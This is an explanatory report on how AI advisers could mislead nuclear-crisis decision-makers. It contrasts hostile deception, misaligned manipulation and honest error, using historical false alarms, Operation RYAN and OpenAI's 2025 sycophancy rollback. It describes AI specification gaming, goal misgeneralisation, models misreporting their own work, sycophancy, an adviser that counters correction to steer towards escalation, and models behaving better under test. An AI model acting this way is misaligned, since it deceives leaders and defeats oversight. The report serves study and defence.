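# Telling apart misaligned AI manipulation, hostile deception and honest error in nuclear crisis advice

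## Three ways AI can distort a leader's judgment in a nuclear crisis

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which the leaders of a nuclear-armed state must judge whether an attack is coming and how to respond. They rarely see the evidence themselves and rely on what sensors, intelligence services and staff report. Some of that information may now come through an AI adviser, a system that summarises, assesses or recommends for leaders or their staff but has no authority to act. An AI adviser can still mislead the person who can order a launch, though public worry about AI and nuclear weapons has mostly concerned machines that could launch missiles themselves.

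A leader can get a false picture of a nuclear crisis in three ways. A hostile state may have planted it, the AI adviser may be steering its users towards an aim that nobody gave it, or the adviser may simply be wrong or too agreeable. The briefing can read the same in every case, but the right response is to trace where a suspect video came from in the first case, stop using the adviser in the second, and consult a second sensor in the third. There are historical cases of false alarms and forgeries, but nobody has publicly documented a misaligned AI manipulating leaders in a nuclear crisis, so the evidence for that possibility comes from laboratories, simulations and incidents in other fields.

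### From sensor to leader

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control, the exercise of the president's authority over nuclear forces, into five functions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired lieutenant general John Shanahan (2025), lists them as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. A warning starts in situation monitoring and ends in decision-making.

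Suppose a satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor over a rival's territory. Radar may then pick up the object and track it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that computers already do much of the sorting, but human operators still interpret the signal. It also describes Pentagon plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. While the operators work, intercepted messages, photographs, agents' reports and footage from the rival's television are also arriving.

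Hostile deception works through the AI adviser's inputs. Another state can forge a speech, alter a satellite image or plant a document where the adviser will read it. Shanahan expects adversaries to try deepfakes of political and military leaders (video, audio or images generated or altered with AI to pass as real), and disinformation tailored to disturb the indicators that warning staff watch. Deepfakes already circulated during the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons.

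The staff now ask the adviser whether the launch fits a known exercise, what the rival's submarines are doing and what the options are. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, describes how a president might come to have such an adviser. Presidents today have a paper binder of reference material, the "Black Book". Someone could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases. Next, the software could use the president's searches to offer information he or she seems to want but does not know how to ask for. Finally, it could recommend courses of action, with the pros and cons of each. Long thinks any of these steps might be reasonable, and that each probably adds risk. The risk seems to jump once the software predicts what a president is looking for, because it then also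 determines what the president does not see.

Misaligned manipulation comes from the AI adviser itself. Its inputs may be sound, but the model selects, words or ranks them to favour an aim it acquired in training. Unintended error can come from the adviser too, when the model invents a fact, misreads a column of figures, or confirms a worried general's fears because the question was leading. Error can also start much earlier, for example in a failed sensor.

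A leader may trust an AI's briefing too much. This tendency to over-trust machines, called automation bias, gets worse when time is short. Shanahan notes that if the plan is to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, a leader may have only minutes to decide; in other crises it may be days or weeks. In aviation and medicine, people working with automated aids accept false alarms, overlook contrary evidence and fail to cross-check. The bias makes any false picture more dangerous, whatever its source. But it is not universal. In a Taiwan crisis simulation that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, players slowed down to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. That is a good habit when a leader has a day to decide, but ten minutes may not be long enough for it.

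Shanahan's larger concern is AI used outside the nuclear system itself, in intelligence, surveillance and conventional planning, where it may shape a leader's view without the leader knowing. A leader who doesn't know that a model drafted part of a briefing has no reason to ask what information the model's text was based on.

### Whose aim, and does it adapt?

Two questions separate the three routes. Whose aim does the distortion serve? And does it adapt when somebody checks?

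Hostile deception means that another state deliberately feeds false material to leaders, their analysts or their AI adviser. This material can include fabricated intelligence, such as false reports, satellite images, intercepts or documents. The distortion serves the state behind it. That state can also adapt its deception, but only as fast as it learns that a forgery has failed. If a fake video fails to convince, for example, the state might supply a second video or a "leaked" order that supports the first.

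In misaligned manipulation, an AI adviser steers its users' beliefs or choices towards an aim they did not give it. It can adapt within a single conversation, for example by producing a new argument for raising the alert level after an analyst rebuts the first.

Unintended error is wrong advice that isn't part of anyone's plan, so no plan depends on defending it. A model that has misread a missile count will probably repeat the mistake until someone supplies the correct figure, and then drop it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view or wishes of the person asking even when that person is wrong, complicates this pattern because a sycophantic answer also changes under questioning, but in whatever direction the questioner leans.

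A compromised adviser fits more than one of these categories. It is an AI adviser whose training or weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) a hostile party has altered to serve its own ends. The distortion arises inside the model, as in misaligned manipulation, but the aim belongs to a foreign government. The aim is surely the more important fact for a leader deciding how to respond, because it means someone distorted the advice on purpose.

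### How training can produce a wrong aim

A language model can acquire an aim that nobody gave it because developers train it rather than write rules for it to follow. They take a neural network with as many as trillions of adjustable numbers and train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it further to converse well. Since late 2024, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, a growing share of progress has come from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a maths problem or a piece of code, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, even if it was a shortcut.

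CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using the judgments of people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This is called specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the measure it was trained on without doing what its designers intended.

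In the other experiment, the measure was fine. An agent learned to run obstacle courses to reach a coin, which during training always lay at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, because training had never distinguished the two. CNAS calls this goal misgeneralisation and suggests a military example, in which a system is trained for tactical success with no regard for escalation. Similarly, an adviser trained on war games in which firmness usually scored well might learn to recommend firmness, and its users might not find out until a crisis in which firmness was the wrong course.

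Neither the arm nor the coin-seeking agent knew it was misleading anyone. Large language models, however, are trained on a great deal of human writing about goals and deception. CNAS argues that this gives them a general ability to recognise when their aims differ from their users' and to hide the difference. In laboratory tests, models have knowingly misreported their own work.

The paper's central distinction is between three sources of trouble: unreliability, misalignment and adversarial compromise. Its example of unreliability is the Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in 1991, where a software timing error let an Iraqi Scud through, killing 28 American soldiers. Better engineering fixes that sort of problem, but it can make misalignment worse. If a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, CNAS points out, a more capable version may only get better at finding them. A misaligned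 system can also pass its tests because its wrong aim happens to produce correct behaviour under test conditions, and its errors are more likely to build on one another. Calabria (2026) argues similarly in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* that, in nuclear affairs, the sophistication that reduces an AI's routine mistakes also makes it better at misleading people.

If this is right, the likely causes of bad advice will shift as models improve. Blunders should become rarer, so a confident and well-argued falsehood from a strong model deserves more suspicion than the same falsehood from a weak one. Sycophancy may not become rarer, since a more capable model may also be better at working out what its user hopes to hear.

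CNAS uses "adversarial compromise" to mean something an enemy does to an AI system. Hostile deception is a broader category, because a forged broadcast can fool a president with no AI adviser involved. CNAS concedes that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same detection tools apply to both.

### Does "intent" mean anything for a machine?

One objection is that an AI model has aims only in a metaphorical sense. It turns input into output and has no intentions, so "misaligned manipulation" is just error under a more frightening name. The opposite objection is that sycophancy should be classed as misalignment rather than honest error, because developers wanted accuracy and training produced agreeableness.

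Sycophancy is largely a misalignment problem in origin. A model that learns to please its raters is much like a robot arm that learns to look as if it is grasping an object. Sycophancy also meets CNAS's broad definition of misalignment, under which a system pursues objectives other than the intended ones. But it doesn't steer leaders towards a particular outcome. A sycophantic adviser will help a hawk towards a strike and a dove towards a stand-down. This can be just as deadly as manipulation, but staff can expose it by having people with different views ask the same question. Sycophancy therefore fits better with unintended error than with manipulation.

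We can judge an AI adviser's intent by its behaviour, without settling what goes on inside it. People say a chess program is "going after the queen" because that description predicts its next moves, whether or not the program experiences anything. For an adviser, the test is whether it consistently steers different users towards the same outcome across different questions, and whether it works around correction.

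In a hypothetical case, three officers each ask an AI adviser whether a rival is preparing to attack. One expects an attack, one doubts it and one has no view. If the answers follow the officers' expectations, the fault is sycophancy. If all three get the same wrong answer, and the adviser abandons it on seeing the original radar data, the fault looks like an ordinary misreading. If all three come away more inclined to strike first, each for a different reason, and the adviser meets every correction with a new argument or leaves the corrected fact out of its next summary, the fault looks more like misalignment. Staff who called it error would wrongly expect the adviser to accept correction next time. CNAS similarly observes that an unreliable system may correct its mistakes, while a misaligned one is more likely to counteract attempts at correction.

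Both parts of the test are necessary. A model can consistently favour escalation because its training text did, yet still change its advice when someone corrects it. Such a model has a dangerous bias, but it isn't manipulating anyone.

The test can detect that an adviser has an aim but not whose aim it is, so it cannot tell a misaligned adviser from a compromised one. It takes many questions, so staff would have to run it well before a crisis. A model that recognises the test may also behave better during it than afterwards.

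### AI advisers in military use in 2026

Public accounts differ on how far AI has entered nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026, participants took it as given that AI was already in parts of the nuclear enterprise. The two statements may be compatible, because the nuclear enterprise includes much more than command systems and formal decisions. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention cybersecurity for nuclear networks as one use. Long notes that machine learning already helps process the satellite images that American planners use to choose nuclear and other targets. Neither use involves AI advising the president. The roundtable's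 participants thought that using AI to support decisions could carry extreme risks.

AI advisers are spreading faster in ordinary military staff work than in nuclear roles. Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office tasks. Agahi reports that the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in the 2026 war against Iran. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, an article mainly about a war-game study, early that year described Anthropic's model Claude, paired with the Pentagon's Maven system, as a daily tool across most of the military. Anthropic and the Pentagon were then in a dispute over limits on the model's use.

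The Pentagon also runs a general platform, GenAI.mil, which it launched in late 2025 and which had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Most of the work seems to be routine. An industry adviser quoted in MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD* says the department has directed its AI agents at paperwork rather than "the pointy end of the spear". Still, officials plan to move the platform to higher classification levels (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI adviser is therefore most likely to influence a nuclear decision today indirectly, through a summary that a staff officer requested, shortened and passed up the chain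 of command.

### What the pledges on human control leave out

In a 2022 pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge that year. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, describes these pledges in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

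The statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024 is narrower. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". This wording omits "informing", so it covers the decision but not the advice behind it. A president who ordered a launch because of a misleading AI summary would still comply with it. The statement is also not binding, and Vaddi would not even call it an agreement, only the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. Shanahan records that the State Department's declaration on military AI was also narrowed. An early draft included the language on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

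Even the 2022 wording would allow AI advisers, since it requires a human to take part but does not bar a machine from doing so too. Few people in the field want a ban. Chris McGuire, another former official on the same ChinaTalk programme, says it is "profoundly wrong" to read American policy as "no AI" in nuclear command systems, because he expects AI to help greatly with early warning.

Newer statements leave the same gap. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This agreement, too, concerns who authorises an action. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and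 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On the same trip, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in a declaration that does not mention AI, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026).

A plan from September 2026 may prove more useful for telling the three routes apart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. A government faced with an alarming video or a strange recommendation could at least ask the other side about it. But it might not believe the answer, particularly if it already suspected the other side of making the video.

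## The false alarms of 1979 and 1983: recognising honest error in minutes

Unintended error has a longer record than the other two routes because nuclear warning systems were producing false alarms long before anyone thought of giving leaders an AI adviser. The two best-known cases are an American alarm on 9 November 1979 and a Soviet one on 26 September 1983. Officers decided within minutes that each alarm was false. Finding the cause was a separate task, and investigators never fully established what caused the American alarm.

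### Eight minutes in November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, ran the warning system from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre and its back-up. It looked like the all-out attack that the officers had rehearsed. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that nobody could have taken it for a local glitch.

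The warning system cross-checked satellites against ground radars. The two detect different things, so something that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Hart and Goldwater's Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), calls this a fundamental feature of the design. Some sensors sent their data both through NORAD's computers and directly to the other command posts.

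Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what happened next in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). In less than sixty seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed things that could not be true in a real mass attack. NORAD's own staff noticed them after about a minute. The satellites were working normally and reported no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles shown on the NORAD display. The duty officers had meanwhile called a threat assessment conference, an emergency telephone call among senior commanders, who judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm.

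The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times, with three minutes of test data on the live system and eight minutes before NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. The figures may differ because one marks the conference's judgment and the other NORAD's formal assessment.

At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The more important disagreement is over whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Wright says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, while Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increased alert for nuclear forces. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure Carter.

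The most famous detail of the 1979 alarm is also the least certain. Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later defense secretary, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning reporting some 250 missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979. But Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story and may have merged it with the alarm of 3 June 1980, which did begin in the small hours, at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, with a missile count that jumped from 2 to 200.

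Software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test of NORAD's new computers, and its output somehow crossed into the live display. Newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong training tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The remedy did not depend on the cause. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer and had not got the money, but afterwards it got a whole test site away from the mountain, at a cost of $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

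### Petrov's five missiles

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that monitored Oko, a new system of early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system signalled a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very bad. RFE/RL reports that Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command.

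Petrov treated the warning as a false alarm. The Arms Control Association quotes his later explanation that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". An American first strike would have used many more, to cripple the Soviet Union before it could reply. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that Petrov distrusted the satellites and that minutes later the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. The usual explanation for the alarm is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had looked like rocket exhaust.

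An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and warning radars can detect it only about halfway through its flight, according to Borning (1987). Petrov therefore had to form a view up to a quarter of an hour before radar could confirm or contradict it. Our knowledge of the 1983 alarm depends heavily on what he told interviewers years later. Historians have nothing comparable to the memos, logs and two official investigations from the 1979 alarm.

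### Why two checks were needed

People often tell the two stories as if the same common sense had saved the world twice. In fact different checks did the work.

The attack on the screens in 1979 made strategic sense because it was an exercise scenario, written to be realistic. Petrov's reasoning in 1983, that a real first strike would involve many more missiles, would have been useless or worse in 1979, when the screens showed a barrage. Officers could dismiss the 1979 alarm because the fault lay downstream of the sensors, which they could check directly. In 1983 the fault was in the satellite system itself, so rechecking its data would not have settled much. The implausibly small number of missiles was more helpful at first.

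The alarm of June 1980 failed both checks and a third one. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message with zeros for the number of attacking missiles, and a failing 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Hart and Goldwater list three signs that the alarm was false: the sensors detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts received different numbers.

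A machine's stated confidence did not help to tell a false alarm from a real attack. In October 1979 one of three radars on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon, as Odom told Brzezinski that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Warning systems were often most useful when they reported no launch. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) argues that the main service of America's warning satellites up to then had been to assure policymakers that nobody had launched anything.

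Luck also helped. Wright points out that tension was fairly low in November 1979, which made officers sceptical from the start. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that a Soviet missile test at the same moment could have made the alarm far more dangerous. Four months later, the Soviets launched four real missiles in a submarine exercise, and one seemed for a time to be heading for the United States. If the test data had leaked onto the screens that morning, the satellites would have detected real launches.

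### Would the same checks expose a deception?

The same checks would expose some deceptions. If a hostile state had broken into NORAD's computers in 1979 and planted a fake attack, it would have looked much like the stray test data, and officers would have caught it in the same way. To fool them, the intruder would also have had to corrupt several of the direct satellite and radar feeds at once and keep them consistent, which is much harder than forging a video.

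The plausibility check is far weaker against an enemy. Petrov's five missiles looked wrong because the number was an accident, but a deceiver would choose a number that fitted what the other side's doctrine led it to expect. Agreement between command posts also loses some of its value, since a random fault tends to produce different errors in different parts of the system, while a planned deception can send every post the same false information. Agahi suggests that AI could help operators spot a faulty sensor by its unusual readings. This might have helped Petrov, but a competent forger would try to make the readings look normal.

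A state planning a strike could also send a few obvious false alarms first, so that officers would dismiss the real one. Officers were used to dismissing warnings, having held 78 conferences in 1979 on detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" at the command posts after staff rejected the false data in June 1980, and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed.

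The checks made in 1979 and 1983 showed that the alarms were false, but not that they were accidental. That was enough to decide against launching missiles. A leader deciding what to do next may also need to know quickly whether a false alarm was an accident, yet Hartinger's investigators still could not say exactly what had gone wrong after four months with full access to the machines.

Governments can misjudge each other's motives even when the error is public. A few days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned Carter of "a tremendous danger" in a message that Secretary of State Vance (1979) forwarded. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, saw the message as the start of a propaganda campaign (*Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*) and wanted a sharp reply. Washington's reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

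### Operation RYAN: reporting what Moscow wanted to hear

Petrov's alarm came during a slower error made by people. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its senior officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence would watch together for signs of a surprise attack. They called the effort RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

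Much of what outsiders know about Operation RYAN, the Soviet effort to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He later published many of Moscow's instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers were to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings at night, and to watch for blood drives and unusual contacts between the government and church leaders or bankers.

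The trouble began when Moscow assumed the West was preparing to attack and asked its officers for signs of this, rather than asking whether it was true. By Gordievsky's account, officers in London mostly didn't believe in the threat, but an officer who reported nothing looked lazy or politically unsound, so they sent what they had. Moscow read the reports as confirmation, grew more worried and asked for more. The reports could mislead without anyone lying. The lights in the ministry really were on, perhaps because the cleaners were in, but few officers would offer that explanation when headquarters hadn't asked for one.

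This is close to sycophancy in a language model, and it also shows how a check against several sources can fail. RYAN's reports from many cities seemed to support each other, but the same questionnaire had shaped them all, so they were not independent in the way that a satellite and a radar are. According to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB also fed some 40,000 weighted factors into a computer model of the balance between the two sides, and a model like that can make slanted reports look like a measurement.

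### How close did Able Archer come to war?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise that rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Gordievsky said that Moscow sent its European stations urgent telegrams about an alert at American bases that had not happened. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went to higher readiness.

Historians disagree about whether the danger was real. The advisory board's review, which the American government released in 2015, concluded that it was and that the United States had missed it. Nate Jones, who campaigned for the review's release, takes a similar view. Simon Miles, in his 2020 article "The War Scare That Wasn't", argues that Soviet intelligence knew NATO's exercises well and that records from the Soviet bloc show no sign that leaders there expected an attack. The CIA had also concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders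 did not think war was imminent.

The dispute is partly over evidence. Those who see a near miss rely on the alerts and on Gordievsky, while the sceptics rely on the lack of panic in Warsaw Pact files. The most important Soviet files are still closed. The available evidence of distortion inside RYAN seems stronger than the evidence that it affected anyone who could have ordered a launch. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service and had to contribute to RYAN, later called it a waste of time. Moscow also had at least one source outside RYAN's reporting loop. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, has said he reported in 1983 that NATO was not preparing to attack.

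### What does not carry over to an AI adviser

When officers saw that the radars had detected nothing, the NORAD display gave them no reason to discount the radars. An AI adviser might generate several, such as jamming or an unfamiliar flight path, and a wrong one might be quite convincing. The display also showed the same thing to everyone, whatever they feared. KGB officers did tailor their reports to their readers, but they did it by telegram over weeks, whereas a language model can tailor its answers between one question and the next.

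In June 1980, different numbers at different command posts pointed to a fault. Such a discrepancy would also be a much weaker clue with an AI adviser, which may give two officers different answers merely because they worded the question differently.

After June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command were told that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's processed warning with data coming directly from the sensors before sending crews to the bombers. Staff could check an AI adviser's summary in the same way, provided they still have a feed that the adviser has not processed and someone on duty who can read it.

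## Sycophancy: the GPT-4o episode and military advice

The KGB officers who sent Moscow the reports it wanted did so knowingly. A language model can develop a similar tendency in training without its developers intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT in which this tendency was so strong that the company withdrew the update within days.

### What went wrong in April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In a test that Bloomberg reported and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells, a user pretended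 to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

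Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The user trial was very unlikely to reveal the sycophancy, since people tend to like answers that agree with them.

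OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said behavioural problems, including hallucination and deception, could now block a launch even when the measurements looked good. Developers have since trained against sycophancy with a reward signal that targets it, as *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes in its references.

People noticed the fault quickly, partly because so many of them were using the model and could compare its answers. A classified AI adviser might have a few dozen users, each of whom sees only their own answers and finds them sensible.

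### How approval turns into agreement

OpenAI's reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward, and some of that reward comes from human judgments. Developers often train a second model to predict those judgments because people cannot rate millions of answers.

Suppose a user writes that a rival's troop movements must mean war. One answer agrees and gives reasons, while another says the movements fit a routine exercise. The person rating the answers doesn't know which is right and finds the first slightly more satisfying. From thousands of such ratings, a reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher, and training the adviser on those scores pushes it towards agreeing with users.

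A small preference can produce a strong habit. In the usual mathematical description, developers maximise reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If agreeing answers earn *d* more reward than disagreeing ones, and β is the strength of the penalty, then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(*d*/β).

With a reward gap of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.05, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time would now agree 88% of the time, even though the raters' preference was slight. Real training involves many conflicting rewards, and a strong reward for accuracy can cancel the effect. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal proof by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia that training on human feedback amplifies sycophancy when answers that endorse a user's belief also tend to earn a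 high learned reward.

TechTarget points out that developers can measure a user's approval during training more easily than whether the advice led to a good decision. The quality of the decision becomes clear only later, and in a nuclear crisis it may never become clear. A leader who stands down after a sceptical briefing and is not attacked still doesn't know whether the rival had been planning to strike and changed its mind.

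### What the measurements show

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the Dubois study to find out which features of a user's message provoke sycophancy. The researchers began with 40 yes-or-no questions that had no clear answer, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They rewrote each question as ten assertions. For example, "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" became a flat statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). Some versions attributed the view to "the user", and some denied the claim.

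GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 graded all 13,200 answers from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and excessive agreement. Answers to questions scored close to zero, while answers to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores also rose with the user's certainty, from statements to beliefs to convictions, and prompts worded as "I believe" drew more sycophancy than those worded as "the user believes".

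Part of the gap between questions and assertions comes from the measure itself, because a model can't score highly for agreement when the user has stated no view. The rise from statements to convictions is better evidence of sycophancy, because those prompts all make a claim and differ only in how firmly the user holds it.

The researchers then tried to reduce the sycophancy in answers to assertions. Their statistical estimates can be converted into the odds of an answer getting a higher sycophancy score:

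| What the researchers did | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with no remedy |
|---|---|
| Told the model not to be sycophantic | about half |
| Told the model to turn the assertion into a question, then answer it | a little over a third |
| Had a separate model write the question and pass it on | about a fifth |

Of the last two remedies, having a separate model do the rewriting worked better than having the answering model do it. With a separate rewriter, the answering model receives only the question, whereas a model that does its own rewriting still has the user's opinion in its input. This suggests that hiding the opinion helps more than rephrasing it.

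Other work also finds that forbidding sycophancy is unreliable. In *SWAY* (2026), telling models not to be sycophantic helped least when users sounded most committed, which is when sycophancy was strongest. Having models reason through the opposite case worked much better for most models, although Claude Haiku overcorrected on some questions and leaned against the user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on disputes in which the user was one of the parties. Telling a small Qwen model to ignore that fact made almost no difference, while GPT-4.1 became significantly biased against the user when told not to be sycophantic.

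Newer models were less sycophantic in the Dubois study. It estimated that the odds of a higher sycophancy score were nearly five times as great for GPT-4o as for GPT-5, and about three times as great as for Sonnet 4.5. But the two graders also disagreed by a factor of about four, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than any absolute score. The trend is encouraging, but all three models date from 2024 or 2025 and developers have since released several newer generations, so the study can't show how sycophantic a current model is.

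The study also used single messages about everyday subjects. Sycophancy was lower on medical and mental-health topics than on hobbies and relationships, perhaps because developers had added more safeguards there. It is unclear whether they have done the same for missile warnings. A crisis would also involve a long exchange, and Dubois and colleagues cite work by Kim and Khashabi in which models readily accepted incorrect reasoning when a user argued back.

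### Why armed forces are worried

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025), an article by Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, looks for technical, organisational and operational elements of sycophancy in military planning. The technical cause is largely the one OpenAI ran into. Raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, and the human writing that models learn from is already mostly affirming, according to the Asser Institute's *[New publication] “Digital yes-men* (2025). Its example is an officer who wants to hear that a target is clear of civilians. A sycophantic assistant might confirm this even though a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

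Kwik argues that sycophancy makes an officer's existing biases worse in the short term and leads the organisation to trust the system too much in the long term. This excessive trust seems especially hard to reverse, because an adviser that keeps agreeing with experienced officers will appear to have good judgment. Kwik recommends changes to the model, training for its users, and procedures for cases that neither prevents, since design alone can never remove the problem. The argument is theoretical, and Kwik presents it as a starting point for more detailed research.

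In June 2026, *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, published an article raising the same concern. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the article called sycophancy a "severe threat" and said it would do far more harm in military use than in daily life. The article named command and control, intelligence assessment and war-gaming as areas where AI might validate a choice that a commander had already made.

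AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, an Italian report on the newspaper's article, lists the proposed remedies, which include "anti-flattery" training and tests of whether a model keeps to the facts under pressure. AI used for command decisions or intelligence would have to present its main assumptions, the evidence against its conclusion and alternative scenarios. Staff would also check one model against others. That check is weaker if every model receives the commander's own wording, because models trained on human approval may all agree with the commander for the same reason, a problem similar to the one Operation RYAN's stations had.

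Any such procedure also needs officers who will contradict a commander when the AI does not. War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* counts 153 *PLA Daily* articles in 2025 asserting that human commanders have final authority over AI-enabled operations, up from 45 in 2018. Over roughly the same period, Xi Jinping's purges removed most of the senior officers on the Central Military Commission. Requiring a human to decide offers less protection when that person has few experienced people around them.

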